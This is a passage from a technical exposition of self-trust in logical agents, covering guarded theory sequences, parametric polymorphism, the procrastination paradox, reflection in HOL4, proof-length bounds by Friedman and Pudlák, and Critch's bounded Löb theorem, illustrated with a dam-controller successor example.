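The induction in step 1 relies on PA being able to prove, in a single statement, that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, record the general result that no sequence of consistent extensions of PA that a program can list has this property. But Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that there are computable sequences of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent, as long as PA cannot prove this about all of them at once.

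Yudkowsky and Herreshoff obtained such a gap by putting a condition on the axioms. Let Guard(n) say that n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. The new axioms of Tₙ are

Guard(n) → ∀x (Prov(n + 1, φ(x)) → φ(x)).

If ZFC is consistent, Guard(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove any particular case by calculation. Each Tₙ therefore still proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But the statement that Guard(n) holds for every n is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, which PA cannot prove. T₀ can prove that any particular later theory is consistent, but it can no longer prove by induction that all of them are.

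This also suggests a proof that the new theories are consistent, which Łełyk and Walsh give for a closely related sequence due to the logician Albert Visser. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest number of a proof of 0 = 1 in it. Then Guard(m) is false, so the extra axioms of Tₘ have no effect and Tₘ is PA. Tₘ₋₁ is PA with the soundness schema for PA, and so on back to T₀, which is the top theory in a finite chain like those in the previous section. ZFC can prove that every system in such a chain is consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could confirm this by calculation and would then prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. T₀ is therefore consistent as long as ZFC is.

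A parent can now approve successors indefinitely, but T₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let Z be the sentence "ZFC is consistent", and add Z to every theory in the sequence. Given Z, every guard holds. If Tₖ₊₁ proved that Z is false, then by the soundness schema Z would be false, which contradicts the axiom Z in Tₖ + Z. So Tₖ + Z proves that Tₖ₊₁ + Z is consistent, and the three-step argument applies again to the theories Tₙ + Z. All of them are inconsistent, including T₀ + Z, so T₀ proves that Z is false.

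T₀ is therefore consistent but not sound. It proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC, although no such number exists if ZFC is consistent. A parent that reasons in T₀ might agree to repair the dam as soon as a program finds a contradiction in ZFC, because it can prove that the program will find one.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, which the 2013 draft also presents, lets every agent in the line use the same theory. It adds to the language of PA a constant κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. Call the theory T(κ), and let □ stand for provability in it. For each formula φ, it has the axiom

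κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ⁻(x)),

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. If φ does not mention κ, then φ⁻ is just φ, and the axiom is an instance of the soundness schema that applies only when κ is positive. T(κ) cannot prove that κ is positive, so it cannot drop the condition, and Löb's theorem has nothing to work on.

An induction shows that T(κ) is sound for every ordinary whole number that κ might stand for:

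- When κ is 0, the new axioms are all true, because the condition κ > 0 fails.
- Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything T(κ) proves is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If T(κ) proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with κ as n, and this is exactly what φ⁻(x) states when κ is n + 1. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

To use the theory, an agent has to state its goal in steps. Suppose that each day the controller of the dam picks an opening and may install a new controller for the following day. It makes a choice only if T(κ) proves that the choice is safe for κ days, meaning that the river stays within its banks for that long. The parent can approve a successor with the same rule as follows:

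1. If κ is 0, there are no days to cover, and any choice is safe for 0 days.
2. If κ is positive, the successor will act tomorrow only on a proof in T(κ) that its choice is safe for κ days. By the axiom, that choice is safe for κ − 1 days.
3. The parent proves directly that today's opening keeps the river within its banks today. Together with the κ − 1 days from tomorrow, this makes κ days.

The parent has shown that its choice is safe for κ days, as its rule requires. The successor loses a day when it passes on its guarantee, but the parent's own day makes up for it, so every generation can apply the same rule. Since the theorems of T(κ) hold for every value of κ, the choice is safe for any number of days.

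However, κ is hard to interpret. The designers can see that κ could be as large as they like, but the agent must allow that κ might be 0. From a successor's proof, it learns only that the conclusion holds if κ is positive, even when the proof is about pure mathematics. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe T(κ), since κ does not describe anything in the agent's world.

### A sound sequence for a narrower class of statements

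At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein found a guarded sequence that is sound. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defined Tₙ as PA with a single additional axiom:

Guard(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The earlier argument also shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. But the new axiom is only a consistency statement, so if every theory in the sequence is consistent, every added axiom is true and the theories are sound. Fallenstein noted that the guard could also test for contradictions in T₀ itself. The argument would then depend only on the consistency of the finite chains that start from PA and add one consistency statement at a time, instead of on the consistency of ZFC.

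Consistency is enough for a parent that wants to know whether something bad will ever happen. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves "for all l, ψ(k, l)", where a program can decide ψ(k, l) for any numbers k and l. If there were a counterexample, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove it by calculation and would be inconsistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can also prove that ψ(k, l) holds for all l. Fallenstein's example of such a goal was "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable, this goal can be written in the right form as "for every time l, the world still exists at time l".

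The argument does not work for a statement that something exists. If Tₙ₊₁ proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC when none does, no single calculation can refute that statement. These theories avoid the false theorem that spoiled the earlier sequence because the derivation of that theorem applied the soundness schema to this kind of statement.

The theories become weaker along the sequence, since Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein argued that the loss is slight, using the *proof-theoretic ordinal*, which logicians assign to a theory as a measure of its strength. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, which is why every chain of successors in the previous section had to stop. Since the proof-theoretic ordinal never rises along the sequence, it must stay the same from some theory onwards, so the agents stop losing strength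 by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories have the same ordinal as PA.

Fallenstein and Soares adapted the sequence to agents that maximise expected utility over an unlimited future. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives t steps after observing o and taking action a. Each step has a discount factor γ(t), and the factors have a finite sum. To take a in place of the fallback f(o), the agent has to prove

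Σ γ(t)·EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γ(t)·EU(o, f(o), t),

where both sums run over all future steps. No finite calculation settles an inequality between two infinite sums, but the agent can replace it with an equivalent statement. For all m and m′,

(the first sum up to step m) + (all the discount factors after step m) ≥ (the second sum up to step m′).

The discount factors after step m add up to the most that the action could still earn. For example, with factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the first ten steps is worth at most 1/1024. The left-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the action's value, and the right-hand side is a lower bound on the fallback's. As m and m′ grow, the two sides approach the original sums. If the utilities, the discount factors and their total are rational numbers that a program can compute, checking the inequality for any given m and m′ is a finite calculation.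 The whole statement has the form "for all m and m′, ψ(m, m′)", so a parent in Tₙ can rely on a successor's proof of it in Tₙ₊₁.

Logicians have since determined how far sequences of this kind can go. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false claim that some number passes a computable test, and there is a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next one 1-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh describe an earlier result by Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov that rules out such a sequence for 2-consistency. A 2-consistent theory must also prove no false claim of the form "there is a number k such that, for all l, ψ(k, l)". The full soundness schema covers claims of this form, so no guard could have made Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence sound.

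### The procrastination paradox

Trusting a successor too much can be as bad as not trusting it at all. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons, "If I do not press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have found a proof that it will still get pressed if I wait again. In both cases the button gets pressed, so I can wait." Since nothing changes between steps, the agent waits at every step and the button never gets pressed.

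In the formal version, the fallback is to press the button, which has an expected utility of 1. Waiting has the expected utility of whatever the agent's policy does next. If the agent's system includes its own soundness schema, the agent can prove that its policy always does at least as well as the fallback. It can therefore prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, which is what it must prove in order to wait.

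Such a system is inconsistent, but the inconsistency does not cause the paradox. The agent's reasoning does not exploit any contradiction, and the paradox also affects consistent systems, such as the first guarded sequence. Suppose the agent at step n waits if it finds a proof in Tₙ that the button will get pressed later, and otherwise presses it. Tₙ proves that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that it will get pressed. Using the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, Tₙ then proves that the button will get pressed in either case, so every agent waits. This fits with T₀'s false theorem that some number m codes a contradiction in ZFC. The agent at step m would be left with PA alone, so it could not rely on its successor and would have to press the button. But there is no such m, so the button never gets pressed.

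The paradox does not seem to depend on the details of formal logic, since it also affects the probabilistic system that Christiano and colleagues designed.

An agent that reasons in ZFC immediately takes its fallback action, pressing the button, because ZFC does not prove its own soundness schema and the agent therefore cannot show that waiting is acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The lack of trust that stops the agent from making a safe rewrite also stops it from leaving the job to a successor that will leave it to another. They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

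Parametric polymorphism meets this condition. An agent using T(κ) can rely on its successor's proof only if κ is positive, and it cannot rule out that κ is 0. It therefore cannot prove that the button will get pressed if it waits, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein's sound sequence of theories also meets the condition, because "the button will get pressed at some time" states that something exists, and an agent using them cannot rely on a successor's proofs of such statements. With discounted utility, the agent also has a reason to press early, since a later press is worth less.

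This protection also rules out some reasonable delegation. If only a successor will be able to reach the button, an agent has good reason to leave the task to it, but an agent in Fallenstein's sequence cannot justify doing so when the goal has no deadline. It can if the goal is to press the button within 100 days, because a finite calculation can decide whether that happens. The agents might still wait until the last day, but one of them will press the button in time because the theories are sound.

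A LessWrong post on open problems in Vingean reflection later noted that parametric polymorphism and a variant of the guarded sequence avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Researchers were still dissatisfied with these methods but, according to the post, had not clearly explained what more they wanted. One concern it raised was whether an agent could trust its own reasoning while treating itself as an ordinary part of the world.

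### Reflection inside a theorem prover

Work on these methods had been almost entirely theoretical until Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, implemented one in software in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). HOL4 already contained a description of HOL, so there were two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic HOL4 uses to prove theorems, and inner HOL is the copy described within it. They wanted to prove, in outer HOL, statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

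Kumar and other colleagues had already shown in HOL4 that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every way of interpreting its symbols that satisfies its axioms. That result did not connect truth in a model to truth in outer HOL, so Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which the symbols of inner HOL have the same meaning as the corresponding symbols of outer HOL. They also wrote a program that proves this match for a given formula, starting with its smallest parts and working up. The program has about 1,800 lines of code, with another 1,000 lines of proof script. If inner HOL proves φ, φ is true in this model and, because of the match, it is also true in outer HOL.

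HOL cannot prove this without a further assumption, by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an uncountable infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by taking unions or sets of all subsets. Set theorists use the same assumption to justify the chain of systems that starts with ZFC. With it, outer HOL can prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" even for a false φ. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the proof in inner HOL cannot use the extra assumption. The method works only once, because a successor that reasons in inner HOL cannot use the assumption either, and so cannot justify a successor of its own in this way.

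They implemented *model polymorphism*, a technique from the report *Vingean Reflection*, to allow repeated use of reflection. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If every version had to keep the same replacement mechanism, a single use of reflection would be enough to verify the system. But the designers may want to let a new version change the mechanism too. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it goes on to permit, behaves safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the statement that there are t distinct strongly inaccessible cardinals. The system installs version v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL that, for every t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v).

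Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves in outer HOL that, given such a proof, C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. Reflection therefore uses up one cardinal. But if the original version is safe up to the first update, and every v it may install is safe for t updates after that, then the original is safe for t + 1 updates. So t + 1 cardinals guarantee safety for t + 1 updates, which is the same relation the system requires of every new version. The count works like κ in parametric polymorphism, except that it refers to something definite, the number of nested cardinals.

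At the top level, someone still has to assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model of HOL built from a *Mahlo cardinal*, a larger infinity whose existence is a stronger but fairly common assumption.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the results, explained that the researchers had turned to software because Fallenstein thought a purely mathematical approach might leave them with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lay. The most important unforeseen difficulty came from HOL's own polymorphism, which allows the same symbol to apply to many types of object. The program had to distinguish the different uses of each symbol and match each use to the right objects in the model. The project showed that a proof checker can carry out the reasoning in full detail, but it did not produce a working self-modifying system. Fallenstein and Kumar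 planned next to model simple agents that use model polymorphism.

### Which successors these methods cover

All of these methods handle a successor with a larger proof budget. They place no limit on the length of the successor's proofs, so a parent that has proved

∀a (□Safe(a) → Safe(a))

for the successor's system also has the sentence about proofs of up to 1,000,000 characters that it needed at the dam. Its own proof can be short, because it relies on a general fact about the successor's system and does not examine any of the successor's proofs.

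Suppose that a successor has stronger axioms than its parent. If the successor's system proves φ, and the parent's system proves "if the successor's system proves φ, then φ", then the parent's system can confirm the successor's proof by calculation and conclude φ. So for any class of statements on which a parent can trust its successor in this way, the successor proves nothing that the parent's axioms do not already imply. The successor may still be far more useful, because it can find proofs that are too long for the parent, but it cannot settle a question about safety that the parent's axioms leave open.

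Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to apply their method to upgrades of proof checkers. The theorem prover Milawa can replace its entire proof checker, but only with one proven to accept nothing beyond what the old checker could prove. They suggested instead requiring a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. This would allow the new checker to prove more than the old one, but whoever approves the change would need assumptions strong enough to show that the new checker is sound.

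These methods work well for a successor with new sensors. Because φ can contain a variable, the soundness schema covers every observation the successor might make. At the dam, that variable can stand for both the rain gauge's reading and the opening of the gate. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a similar principle in HOL4, where a single theorem covers infinitely many values of a number. It requires a separate proof in inner HOL about each value. The parent can therefore approve a successor that will read the gauge every minute for a year, even though the parent never sees a reading.

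But the parent has to be able to describe the readings in advance. Fallenstein and Soares assume a finite set of possible observations, a probability for each, and a definition of the expected utility of each action after each observation. A parent that understands rain gauges can meet these assumptions. If the successor will invent a kind of sensor that the parent cannot describe, the parent cannot state the theorem it needs to prove.

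## Results on proof length since the 1970s and what they let a parent trust

Neither Löb's theorem nor the workarounds of 2012 to 2015 limit the length of the successor's proofs. If the parent considers only proofs short enough for the successor to write, the obstacle partly disappears, because for any fixed length budget S can prove that whatever the successor proves within it is true. But that proof must fit within the parent's own budget.

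### Checking every string

For any sentence φ and any fixed number k, S proves

□_k φ → φ.

The argument for a single text t also works for all strings of up to k characters. Either one of them is a proof of φ, in which case S proves φ, or none is, and S can prove this by checking each string. The implication follows in both cases, whether φ is true or false.

Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because its proof fails once the boxes have length limits. Let L now be equivalent to "if L has a proof of at most m characters, then φ", for some m smaller than k. Löb's argument still leads to a proof of L, but that proof contains the proof of □_k φ → φ, with its whole list of strings, so it is far longer than m characters. The argument therefore cannot conclude that L has a proof within the limit.

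The list also makes this method useless in practice. With an alphabet of 64 symbols and k = 100, there are 64¹⁰⁰ strings of full length, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. The parent's proof, or *certificate*, has to deal with each of them, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For the successor at the dam, which has a budget of 1,000,000 characters, the number of strings has about 1.8 million digits. The parent has 1,000 characters, so it could check all the one-character strings but not all the two-character strings.

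### The bounds of Friedman and Pudlák

Logicians began to study limits of this kind in the 1970s, for reasons unrelated to machines that build successors. In 1971 Rohit Parikh studied theories that are inconsistent but in which any proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write down. *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998), a survey by Pavel Pudlák, describes a version that adds to arithmetic a notion of "small" number with three axioms: 0 is small, x + 1 is small whenever x is, and a tower of powers 2^2^…^2 containing 2¹⁰⁰ twos is not small. The axioms are inconsistent, because one can count from 0 up to the tower. But even with the best shortcuts, deriving the contradiction takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ characters. A successor with these axioms and a budget of a million characters would never reach it, so trusting a system up to a budget is a weaker demand than trusting it to be consistent.

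Harvey Friedman turned to the consistency of S itself in an unpublished manuscript of 1979. Write Con_S(n) for the sentence "S has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n characters". Friedman showed that S cannot prove this sentence too briefly, and asked whether it has proofs of *polynomial* length, meaning that their length is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, times a constant. Pudlák proved in 1986 that it does, and sharpened both bounds in 1987. Pudlák's survey states them as follows:

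- **Upper bound.** Suppose that S has finitely many axioms and is *sequential*, which roughly means that it can code any finite sequence of its objects as a single object. Then S proves Con_S(n) in polynomial length. The same holds for PA and for ZF set theory, although they have infinitely many axioms.
- **Lower bound.** Suppose that S is consistent, contains a weak arithmetic known as Q, and has axioms that a computer can verify quickly when given a suitable hint. Then there is a number ε > 0 such that every proof of Con_S(n) in S has more than n^ε characters.

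The lower and upper bounds are close if the proof rules let one name an object after proving that it exists. A finitely axiomatised sequential system then needs at least a constant times n/(log n)² characters, and a constant times n is enough. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) thinks the lower bound probably also holds for some other styles of proof, such as natural deduction.

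Results on proof length depend on whether length is counted in characters or in lines. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss 2021) lists finding lower bounds for PA as an open problem when length is counted in lines. A single line can be enormous, so a limit on lines would do little to limit the storage a proof needs.

### How the short proofs work

The short proofs never look at individual strings. A proof of at most n characters can contain only formulas of at most n characters, so it is enough to reason about formulas of limited complexity. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences, but for each n it has a formula True_n that defines truth for formulas up to *depth* n, where depth measures how far connectives and quantifiers are nested inside one another. With this formula, a finitely axiomatised S can argue as follows:

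1. The axioms of S are true according to True_n.
2. The rules of inference lead only from true formulas to true formulas.
3. So if every line is true in all proofs of at most x characters, the same goes for proofs of at most x + 1 characters. Applying this n times, starting from 0, covers all proofs of at most n characters.
4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true according to True_n, so no such proof contains it.

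Artemov's selector proof examines one given proof in the same way, while this argument covers every proof up to a certain length.

The definitions of truth must also be short. The obvious definition of truth at depth n + 1 uses True_n several times, so the formula at least doubles in length at every step. Pudlák avoids this by using a method he credits to Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff to rewrite the definition so that True_n appears only once. For example, "A(x) and A(y)" becomes "for every z, if z = x or z = y, then A(z)".

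The linear bound also uses the fact that any n-character proof of a contradiction can be turned into one whose formulas have depth of only about √n. Defining and reasoning about truth for formulas of depth d takes about d² characters, which is about n when d = √n.

A parent needs soundness rather than consistency, but it can use almost the same argument. S proves that Safe(a) is true according to True_n exactly when Safe(a) holds. If every line of every short proof is true, it follows that

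∀a (□_n Safe(a) → Safe(a)),

with all the openings covered at once.

### Why the certificate cannot be much shorter

The proof of the lower bound uses a sentence about its own short proofs. Friedman (2017) gives a compact version of the argument in *Goedel's Second*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. This version relies on the *proof expansion function* E, where E(m) bounds the length of proof that S needs to verify that a given m-character proof exists.

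1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that S proves equivalent to "D has no proof of at most m characters".
2. Suppose that D does have such a proof. S can verify this in E(m) characters, and so refute D. Together with the proof of D, this makes a contradiction in S of about m + E(m) characters.
3. So if S has no contradiction that short, D has no proof of at most m characters, and D is true.
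4. S can carry out this reasoning itself. With n equal to about m + E(m), it has a short proof of Con_S(n) → D.
5. If S could prove Con_S(n) in noticeably fewer than m characters, adding the short proof from step 4 would give a proof of D with at most m characters. Step 3 rules this out.

A proof of Con_S(n) therefore needs about m characters, and how m compares with n depends on E. If E(m) is m², then m is about √n. In 1979 Friedman assumed squaring and applied it twice, getting a lower bound of about n^(1/4). The 2017 version applies it once and gives n^(1/2). By then Friedman suspected that E(m) is only slightly larger than m, perhaps by a logarithmic factor, and that Pudlák had already worked this out.

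### The budget a parent needs

Friedman and Pudlák did not apply their bounds to agents, so this application is an inference. Suppose that opening 70 would flood the valley, and that S has a short refutation of Safe(70). Any proof of a contradiction in S could be extended by a few characters into a proof of Safe(70). If the parent has proved that every proof of Safe(70) within the successor's budget of n characters is correct, adding the refutation proves that S has no contradiction of about n characters. A proof that justifies blanket trust in the successor is therefore about as hard to write as a proof of Con_S(n), and the same lower bound on length applies to it.

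If the bound is n/(log n)², with base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, a certificate for a budget of 1,000,000 characters must be at least 2,500 characters long, but the parent at the dam has room for only 1,000. For a budget of a billion characters, the certificate must be more than a million characters long.

In a system with a linear upper bound, a parent can vouch for any successor whose budget is below a certain fraction of its own. Once the budgets are large enough for the bounds to apply, it cannot vouch for a successor whose budget is exponentially larger. The range in between is less clear. Given only the lower bound n^ε, a certificate of √n characters might be possible, and the parent at the dam could then just approve its successor, but Pudlák's constructions do not produce a certificate that short.

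A parent can trust a successor with extra information more easily than one with extra budget. If the successor will read a rain gauge, the truth definition covers every possible reading r along with every opening a, so the parent does not need a separate certificate for each reading. But the parent still has to vouch for a successor with the same budget as its own. If a certificate takes more than one character for each character of the successor's budget, the parent's budget is slightly too small to certify even an exact copy of itself with a new gauge.

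Repeated handovers make this worse. Suppose a certificate for budget n takes 10n characters. A parent with 1,000,000 characters can approve a successor with 100,000, which can approve one with 10,000, and after six handovers the budget is one character. If a certificate takes n² characters, the budgets fall from 1,000,000 to 1,000, then to 31, then to 5. As with the chains of ever weaker systems, each generation has to be less capable than the one before, but here it loses budget instead of axioms.

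Whether budgets have to shrink depends on constants that the published bounds leave open. Those bounds don't rule out a certificate of n/2 characters, which would let the budget double at every handover. Such a short certificate seems unlikely given Pudlák's construction, which has to write out truth definitions and prove facts about them. Friedman has said that it is unclear what the actual numbers are for realistic formal systems, and that he considers this important future research.

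A parent needs only a very short proof to learn that a certificate exists. Pudlák's survey shows that S proves "Con_S(n) is provable" with a number of characters that grows only like log n. The proof takes the trivial argument that Artemov keeps out of selector proofs and applies it to all the short strings at once. This quantifies the predicament of Weaver's machine, which could show that a proof existed but could not write it out. To infer Con_S(n) itself, the parent would again need soundness.

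If the parent's system had an additional axiom stating that S is consistent at every length, it could prove Con_S(n) by substituting a particular n, and the length of that proof would again grow like log n. In the dam example, the number 1,000,000 has only 20 binary digits. The parent could then approve a successor with an enormous budget, provided that the successor reasons in S without the axiom. Each such approval passes to a weaker system, so the chain cannot go on forever.

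### Successors with stronger axioms

Suppose instead that the successor reasons in S + A, where S cannot prove A. If proofs can be any length, the parent can trust such a successor only about statements that the parent's own axioms already imply. Limiting their length sometimes lets the parent trust axioms that it could never prove. At the dam, the parent would have to show that S + A has no contradiction up to a length slightly above the successor's budget, because a proof of a false Safe(a) could be combined with a calculation refuting it to give a contradiction of about that length.

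*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives an example in which the certificates have polynomial length. Its axiom A is a "slow" consistency statement for PA. The axiom uses a function F that grows too fast for PA to prove that the calculation of F(n) ends for every n. It states that whenever the calculation of F(n) ends, the part of PA with induction only for formulas up to the nth level of complexity is consistent. PA cannot prove A, but it can prove that, for all n, if the calculation of F(n) ends, then PA + A has no proof of a contradiction with at most n characters. For each particular n, PA also has a polynomial-length proof that the calculation ends. Combining this with the general proof gives a certificate for that n.

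Pavel Hrubeš found that such axioms are common. As Pudlák reports, if S is sequential and finitely axiomatised, then for any consistent theory T that extends S and has easily checked axioms, there is a true sentence that T cannot prove but S can vouch for in this way. Hrubeš built the sentence by self-reference, so a designer would have no reason to want it as an axiom.

The most natural axiom to add is the ordinary consistency of S. Pudlák conjectured that S has no polynomial-length certificates for S together with this axiom. One reason is that certificates can be chained: if R has polynomial-length certificates for S, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. If every system had polynomial-length certificates for itself plus its own consistency, each would therefore also have them for the result of adding consistency statements any fixed number of times. The certificates would still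 grow quickly with each link because the polynomials are composed, so two links with certificates of length n² can give length n⁴. Proving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard.

### A separate proof for each k, or one proof for all

S can prove □_k φ → φ for k = 1, for k = 2 and so on, but these are separate proofs. A *uniform proof* would be a single proof of

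∀k (□_k φ → φ).

Saying that φ has a proof of at most k characters for some k is the same as saying that φ has a proof. The uniform statement is therefore equivalent to □φ → φ, with no limit on proof length, and by Löb's theorem S proves it only if S proves φ.

The lower bound leads to the same conclusion for consistency. If S had one proof that Con_S(n) holds for every n, substituting a particular n would give a proof of Con_S(n) whose length grows like log n. For large enough n, that is shorter than the lower bound of n^ε, so S has no single proof covering every n. Pudlák points out that this is a roundabout way of deriving Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and that one could therefore call Friedman's bound the finite version of that theorem.

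There is also a statement between these two. Verbrugge and Visser (1994), in *A small reflection principle for bounded arithmetic*, showed that even a weak system of arithmetic proves, in a single sentence, that every instance is provable:

∀k □(□_k φ → φ).

In their version, k limits the number that codes the proof rather than the proof's length in characters. Their system is too weak for the argument that checks every string, so they used truth definitions like Pudlák's. The system proves that a certificate exists for every k, but it cannot remove the outer box to obtain the uniform statement.

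A short program can still write the certificates, much as Artemov's procedure s writes its proofs. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, counts such a procedure as a form of uniformity that Gödel's theorem allows. But the program saves the parent no space, because the parent would still have to write out the certificate for the given budget. The certificates may also rely on different axioms. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a proof of "for any n, F(n)" non-compact if the proofs of its instances do not all fit into one finitely axiomatised part of PA. His example is the standard proof that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts.

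So far φ has been the same sentence for every k. A uniform proof becomes possible in more interesting cases if the sentence changes along with the limit. Let p(k) be a statement about an agent whose own budget is k, such as "the agent with budget k opens the gate". If its code tells it to open the gate whenever it finds a proof of p(k) of at most k characters, then S can read this off from the code and prove

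∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k))

in one short proof. This does not reduce to a statement about unlimited proofs, because each p(k) comes with its own limit. Separate proofs of these implications would reveal nothing about the agent, since S has one for each k whatever p happens to be. A uniform proof is the starting point of the bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

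## Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, 2016

Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI, proved this theorem to settle a question about cooperation between programs. His colleagues had been studying programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Game theorists usually conclude that rational players who meet only once will both defect.

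The conclusion can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code before they choose. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. But the arrangement is fragile because, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, the program does not cooperate with one that behaves identically but is formatted differently.

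In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues based cooperation on proofs about behaviour. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves p, FairBot cooperates with its copy, by definition. PA can prove this, so PA ⊢ □p → p, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ p. Two FairBots therefore cooperate.

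No computer could run this FairBot, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence has a proof. In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch wrote that his biggest complaint about the 2014 paper was that its "agents" were abstract mathematical functions, not algorithms. According to MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016), other readers objected to the use of halting oracles, imaginary devices that can tell whether any program will ever stop, and worried that some of the results would not carry over to finite computations.

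The limit on proof length gave a reason to think that they might not. Suppose FairBot searches only proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters. S can still prove that if p has a proof that short, then p is true. But Löb's theorem requires S to prove the same implication for proofs of any length, and a proof too long for FairBot to find would not make it cooperate. Critch wondered whether Löb's theorem might be like Hilbert's hotel, which can take another guest when full only because it has infinitely many rooms.

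In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch reported that infinite resources did not cause the problem. Several people had told him they expected a bounded version to hold, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and had begun to suspect it was false. Pudlák's results on short consistency proofs were almost enough to prove it. However, the code of these agents often refers to the lengths of proofs about the agents themselves, and most of Critch's work went into handling this.

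### The theorem

The statement uses the proof expansion function E, where E(m) bounds how many characters S needs to verify that a given m-character proof exists. Critch allowed E to be any increasing computable function. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) restated the theorem for the case where E(m) is a constant times m. They reasoned that a computer can check proofs in realistic systems in time proportional to their length.

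**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable k. Let f be a computable function such that, for every constant c, f(k) is greater than E(c·log k) once k is large enough. If

S ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)),

then there is a number k̂ such that

S ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

The hypothesis and the conclusion each state that a single proof covers all relevant values of k. The hypothesis only needs to hold from some value of k onwards. The threshold k̂ is an ordinary whole number, although Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, worried that an agent reasoning in PA could not rule out a nonstandard one.

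The budget f(k) has to grow faster than E(c·log k), the work needed to check a proof of c·log k characters, for every constant c. If E is linear, f has to outgrow every multiple of log k, which k, √k and (log k)² all do. If E(m) = m², f has to outgrow every multiple of (log k)², and f(k) = k still qualifies. If E(m) = 2^m, f(k) = k fails, because with base-2 logarithms E(c·log k) is k^c, which is greater than k for any c above 1.

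Some condition of this kind is necessary. A proof of p(k) has to contain the number k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. If f(k) were smaller than that, no proof of p(k) could fit within the limit. S could prove this, so it could also prove the hypothesis for any formula p, including a false one.

Critch (2019) published the theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* presents it as a result about proof systems with bounded resources, such as theorem provers and formal verification software.

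### What the proof needs

The bounded argument needs the facts about provability that Löb used, with lengths attached, and it needs conventions that keep the lengths small.

Critch again counted length in characters, and assumed that S uses binary or a similar notation for numbers. Textbooks often write a number k in PA as 0 with k successor symbols in front. In that notation, stating p(k) would take more than k characters, so an agent with a budget of k could never find a proof of it. Critch also assumed that a proof can introduce abbreviations, so that a long repeated expression needs to appear in full only once.

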